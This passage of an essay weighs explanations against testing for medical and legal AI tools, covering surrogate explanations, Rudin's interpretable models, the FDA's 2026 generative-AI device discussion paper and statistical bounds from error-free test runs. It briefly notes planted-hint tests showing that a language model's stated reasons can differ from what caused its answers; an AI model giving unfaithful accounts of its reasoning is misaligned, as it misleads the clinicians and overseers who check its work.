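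Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar argument the same year about a common technique for explaining opaque models. Developers fit a second, simpler model to imitate the opaque one and show users the simpler model's reasons. Those reasons explain only the simpler model, and two nearly identical patients may get quite different ones. The user gains only a feeling of understanding and may become less careful. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate on how a system performs when its intended users operate it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They also suggested letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, much as the council did when it removed the line about the daughter.

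Both arguments apply more strongly to the reasons that a language model writes. Developers fit an imitation to the original model's outputs and can measure how often the two agree, but nobody fits a language model's stated reasons to the causes of its answers. The tests with planted hints showed how much the reasons and causes can differ. However, Ghassemi, Babic and their colleagues were criticising accounts of what caused an output. A link to the line about the rash gives a doctor something to check, whether or not that line caused the recommendation.

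### Trust in a reliable process

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argued that using a second algorithm to explain the first leads to a regress, because the doctor then needs a reason to trust the second. To stop the regress, they proposed a principle from the theory of knowledge, that a person is justified in believing something if it comes from a process that usually produces true results. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if there is good evidence that the system is reliable. That evidence includes formal checks of the software, tests of how it copes with altered inputs, its record in earlier use, and expert judgement.

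Durán and Jongsma applied this conclusion only to believing the assistant's output, not to acting on it. Even if the assistant reliably predicts which drug will clear the infection, someone still has to decide whether a small risk of an allergic reaction is worth taking.

Their argument also faces an old difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. Any output comes from many processes at once, and they may differ in reliability. When the antibiotic assistant responds, the same language model is answering a medical question, answering a question about kidney infections, and reading scanned notes about allergies. It might be right 97% of the time on medical questions in general and 70% of the time when it reads scanned allergy notes. The principle does not determine which figure the doctor should use.

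### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agreed in 2019 that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but concluded that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read in the first place. She argued that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which.

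Rudin also disputed the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. She wrote that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data are meaningful facts in a table and developers have prepared them carefully. Her best example is a short list of rules that predicted new arrests in Florida records about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret score in the *Loomis* case. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can see that it uses gender only in the first rule, whereas Loomis and the state could not establish how COMPAS used gender. The readable pneumonia model also supports Rudin's view, since it slightly outperformed a random forest.

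These are prediction tasks with a fixed output, but nobody has built a readable model that can turn a hospital file into a discharge summary or draft a legal argument. Rudin's principle rules out an opaque model only when a readable one performs as well, so it is a strong argument against secret risk scores but has little bearing on drafting tools.

Developers can still divide a task so that the generative model handles only the language and readable rules determine the decision. The antibiotic assistant and the council's system could both work this way. At least one real product, from the company UpDoc, already does, and the FDA cleared it in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational exterior around a fixed protocol. Dividing the task also makes testing easier, because "Does the file record a penicillin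 reaction?" has a right answer, whereas "What should this patient get?" may not. But the method works only where someone can write adequate rules.

### Assessing a device as if it were a doctor

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with a proposal that resembles London's. The paper is not policy. It sets no expectations for evidence and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

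The FDA would first place each function of a device on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, from giving information, through directing the user to act and acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics, the paper's examples include these:

| The function | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
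|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs the user | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The riskier the function, the more evidence the developer would need. The FDA modelled that evidence on medical training, where nobody tests students on every case they will meet. The developer would first run benchmarks, which are large sets of test cases, on the finished product and not just the underlying model. These benchmarks could test whether the device recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty, calculates doses correctly, gives consistent answers to reworded questions and serves different groups of patients equally well.

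For clinical confirmation, the developer could then run the device on past patients' data, run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden, try it on actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The device might be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", a phrase Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes from the paper. After the device went on sale, the manufacturer would repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of the device's work and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether stronger monitoring of this kind could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale.

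The choice of testing method matters. If a hospital had tested the 1990s pneumonia model with its outputs hidden, doctors would have kept sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. Those patients would have survived, and the model's low risk estimates for them would have looked correct.

Explanation has only an indirect role in the proposal. None of the ten benchmark elements Innolitics lists is an explanation of why the device gave an output. The closest are expressing uncertainty and communicating clearly (which includes attention to automation bias). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA counts limited transparency into the underlying models among the risks. The agency also suggests that a function may be riskier when its users cannot judge its output for themselves, as patients often can't. Arnold & Porter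 notes that the FDA links this point to the Cures Act's requirement that professionals be able to review the basis of a recommendation. An explanation that helped users check an output might therefore lower a device's risk and the amount of evidence it needs, although the FDA has not said so.

According to Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, the FDA said in a 2024 summary that numerical performance tests may be insufficient for generative AI, and that qualitative methods could help describe a model's transparency and explainability.

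### Reactions to the proposal

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for their tools' safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA's agreement would weaken the responsibility argument for explanation.

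The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported rigorous testing in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but objected to the word "competency", which implies a general ability like a person's. It preferred to test each task a device is meant to perform and record where the device is unreliable. That is closer to London's position than the FDA's analogy is. The Chamber also warned that sharp lines between risk categories would tempt manufacturers to design around the lines instead of the risks.

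The American Medical Association has called for oversight based on risk, but its *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* also records a policy of promoting transparency and explainability so that physicians have enough information to make sound decisions.

Some lawyers and regulatory experts doubt that the scheme is workable as it stands. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports questions about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA does not discuss how developers should determine a device's requirements, which ought to come before any discussion of how to test it. Lenz adds that the agency has previously offered to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.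 The number of test cases is also unsettled, and the FDA has asked for advice on it.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the developer of the antibiotic assistant tests it on 300 patients' cases, and independent doctors find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, or 100 serious errors in 10,000 consultations. For error-free tests of about 30 cases or more, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

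| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Serious errors per 10,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The upper rows matter because an overall result can hide a high error rate in a small group. If 30 of the 300 patients had a penicillin allergy, the test result is consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5% for patients like them. If only three had a severe reaction recorded in a scanned letter, the assistant could be wrong about most such patients and still have passed the test.

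These figures assume that the test cases resemble real ones and that the doctors notice every serious error. Running the same 300 cases a hundred times would produce 30,000 outputs, but from only 300 patients. A developer could test many more cases by having another language model grade the answers, which the FDA appears willing to consider if the grader is independent. Suppose the grader catches 80% of serious errors and misses the rest at random. If it found none in 30,000 cases, the highest plausible rate of serious errors would be 1.25 in 10,000, slightly above the 1 in 10,000 for a grader that catches them all. But if the grader had the same misconception as the assistant, it would miss the resulting errors no matter how many cases were tested.

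Defenders of testing can answer that doctors face no stricter test. A licensing exam of a few hundred questions cannot detect a mistake that a doctor makes once in 10,000 patients either, and an assistant with 100 serious errors in 10,000 consultations might still be safer than the average doctor. Current practice is the right comparison, but an exam is weaker evidence about a model, because a doctor who passes has also spent years treating patients under supervision. The models in Afolabi's study did well on exam questions until the researchers added a misleading line.

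The same arithmetic applies to explanations. A developer who checks 300 explanations and finds all of them faithful cannot rule out that 1% of the rest are unfaithful.

### What a larger test cannot supply

Even a perfect measurement of the error rate would not give the doctor grounds to trust the answer about this patient. A developer could have the assistant attach a confidence level to each answer, and then test whether the levels are accurate. Suppose it marks 1,000 answers as 90% certain and 900 of them are right. The right answers might include 837 of the 900 for patients without a drug allergy (93%) and 63 of the 100 for patients with one (63%). The 90% label would then be accurate on average but far too high for the woman with the childhood rash.

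The developer could test allergic patients separately, but this patient is also 70, has a kidney infection and has recently been in hospital. Each of these details leaves fewer patients like her in the test data. The doctor can still open her notes and the guideline to check the facts that a safe choice depends on.

Test results also reflect the conditions of the test. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 consultations a month at a hospital, and doctors review a random 100 of them. An update then stops the assistant from reading scanned letters, and serious errors rise to 1% of consultations. The reviewers have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of these errors in the first month, during which about 100 patients receive seriously wrong advice. A screen that lists the documents the assistant has read might alert a doctor on the first day. Explanations do not guarantee such a warning, since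 MYCIN kept explaining its choices after better drugs had appeared. But a developer who knows that a model relies on the markers of one hospital's scanners can predict that it will fail elsewhere.

Testing is least useful to a person who wants to contest a decision. If the council's model decides 10,000 applications and gets 97% of them right, 300 people have received a wrong decision. The 97% figure helps the council choose a system, but it is the same for every applicant, so it can't show whether the elderly man is one of the 300. An appeal panel can find that out only by examining the facts and rules behind his refusal.

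### Testing when there is no answer key

Testers can check some legal work against right answers, such as whether a cited case exists or a contract contains a termination clause. Lawyers can also grade answers about settled law, as they did for the research tools. London's argument about medicine applies to these tasks with little change.

Testing is harder to apply to the question in the coma patient's lawsuit if no court in the state has decided whether the filing deadline is paused for an unconscious adult. A tester could consult ten experienced lawyers, much as the FDA would consult a panel of clinicians. If six think the deadline was paused and four think it wasn't, a model that agrees with the majority has matched an opinion that may be mistaken. Medicine has the same problem whenever a question has no single correct answer, but doctors can often check a panel's view later against what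 happened to patients.

The tester could instead wait for the court's ruling and score the model on whether it predicted the result. That measures prediction, and a model might predict well by learning that a particular judge usually sides with hospitals, which is no reason for deciding a case that way. It would also score full marks for matching a line of decisions that a higher court later overturned as wrong.

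Graders can also assess the argument itself by checking whether the draft describes its precedents correctly, deals with contrary decisions and reaches a conclusion that follows. They can do this for hundreds of drafts and calculate an error rate, so testing can help even here. But this tests the model's stated reasons, so it would not work on a model that gave only a conclusion.
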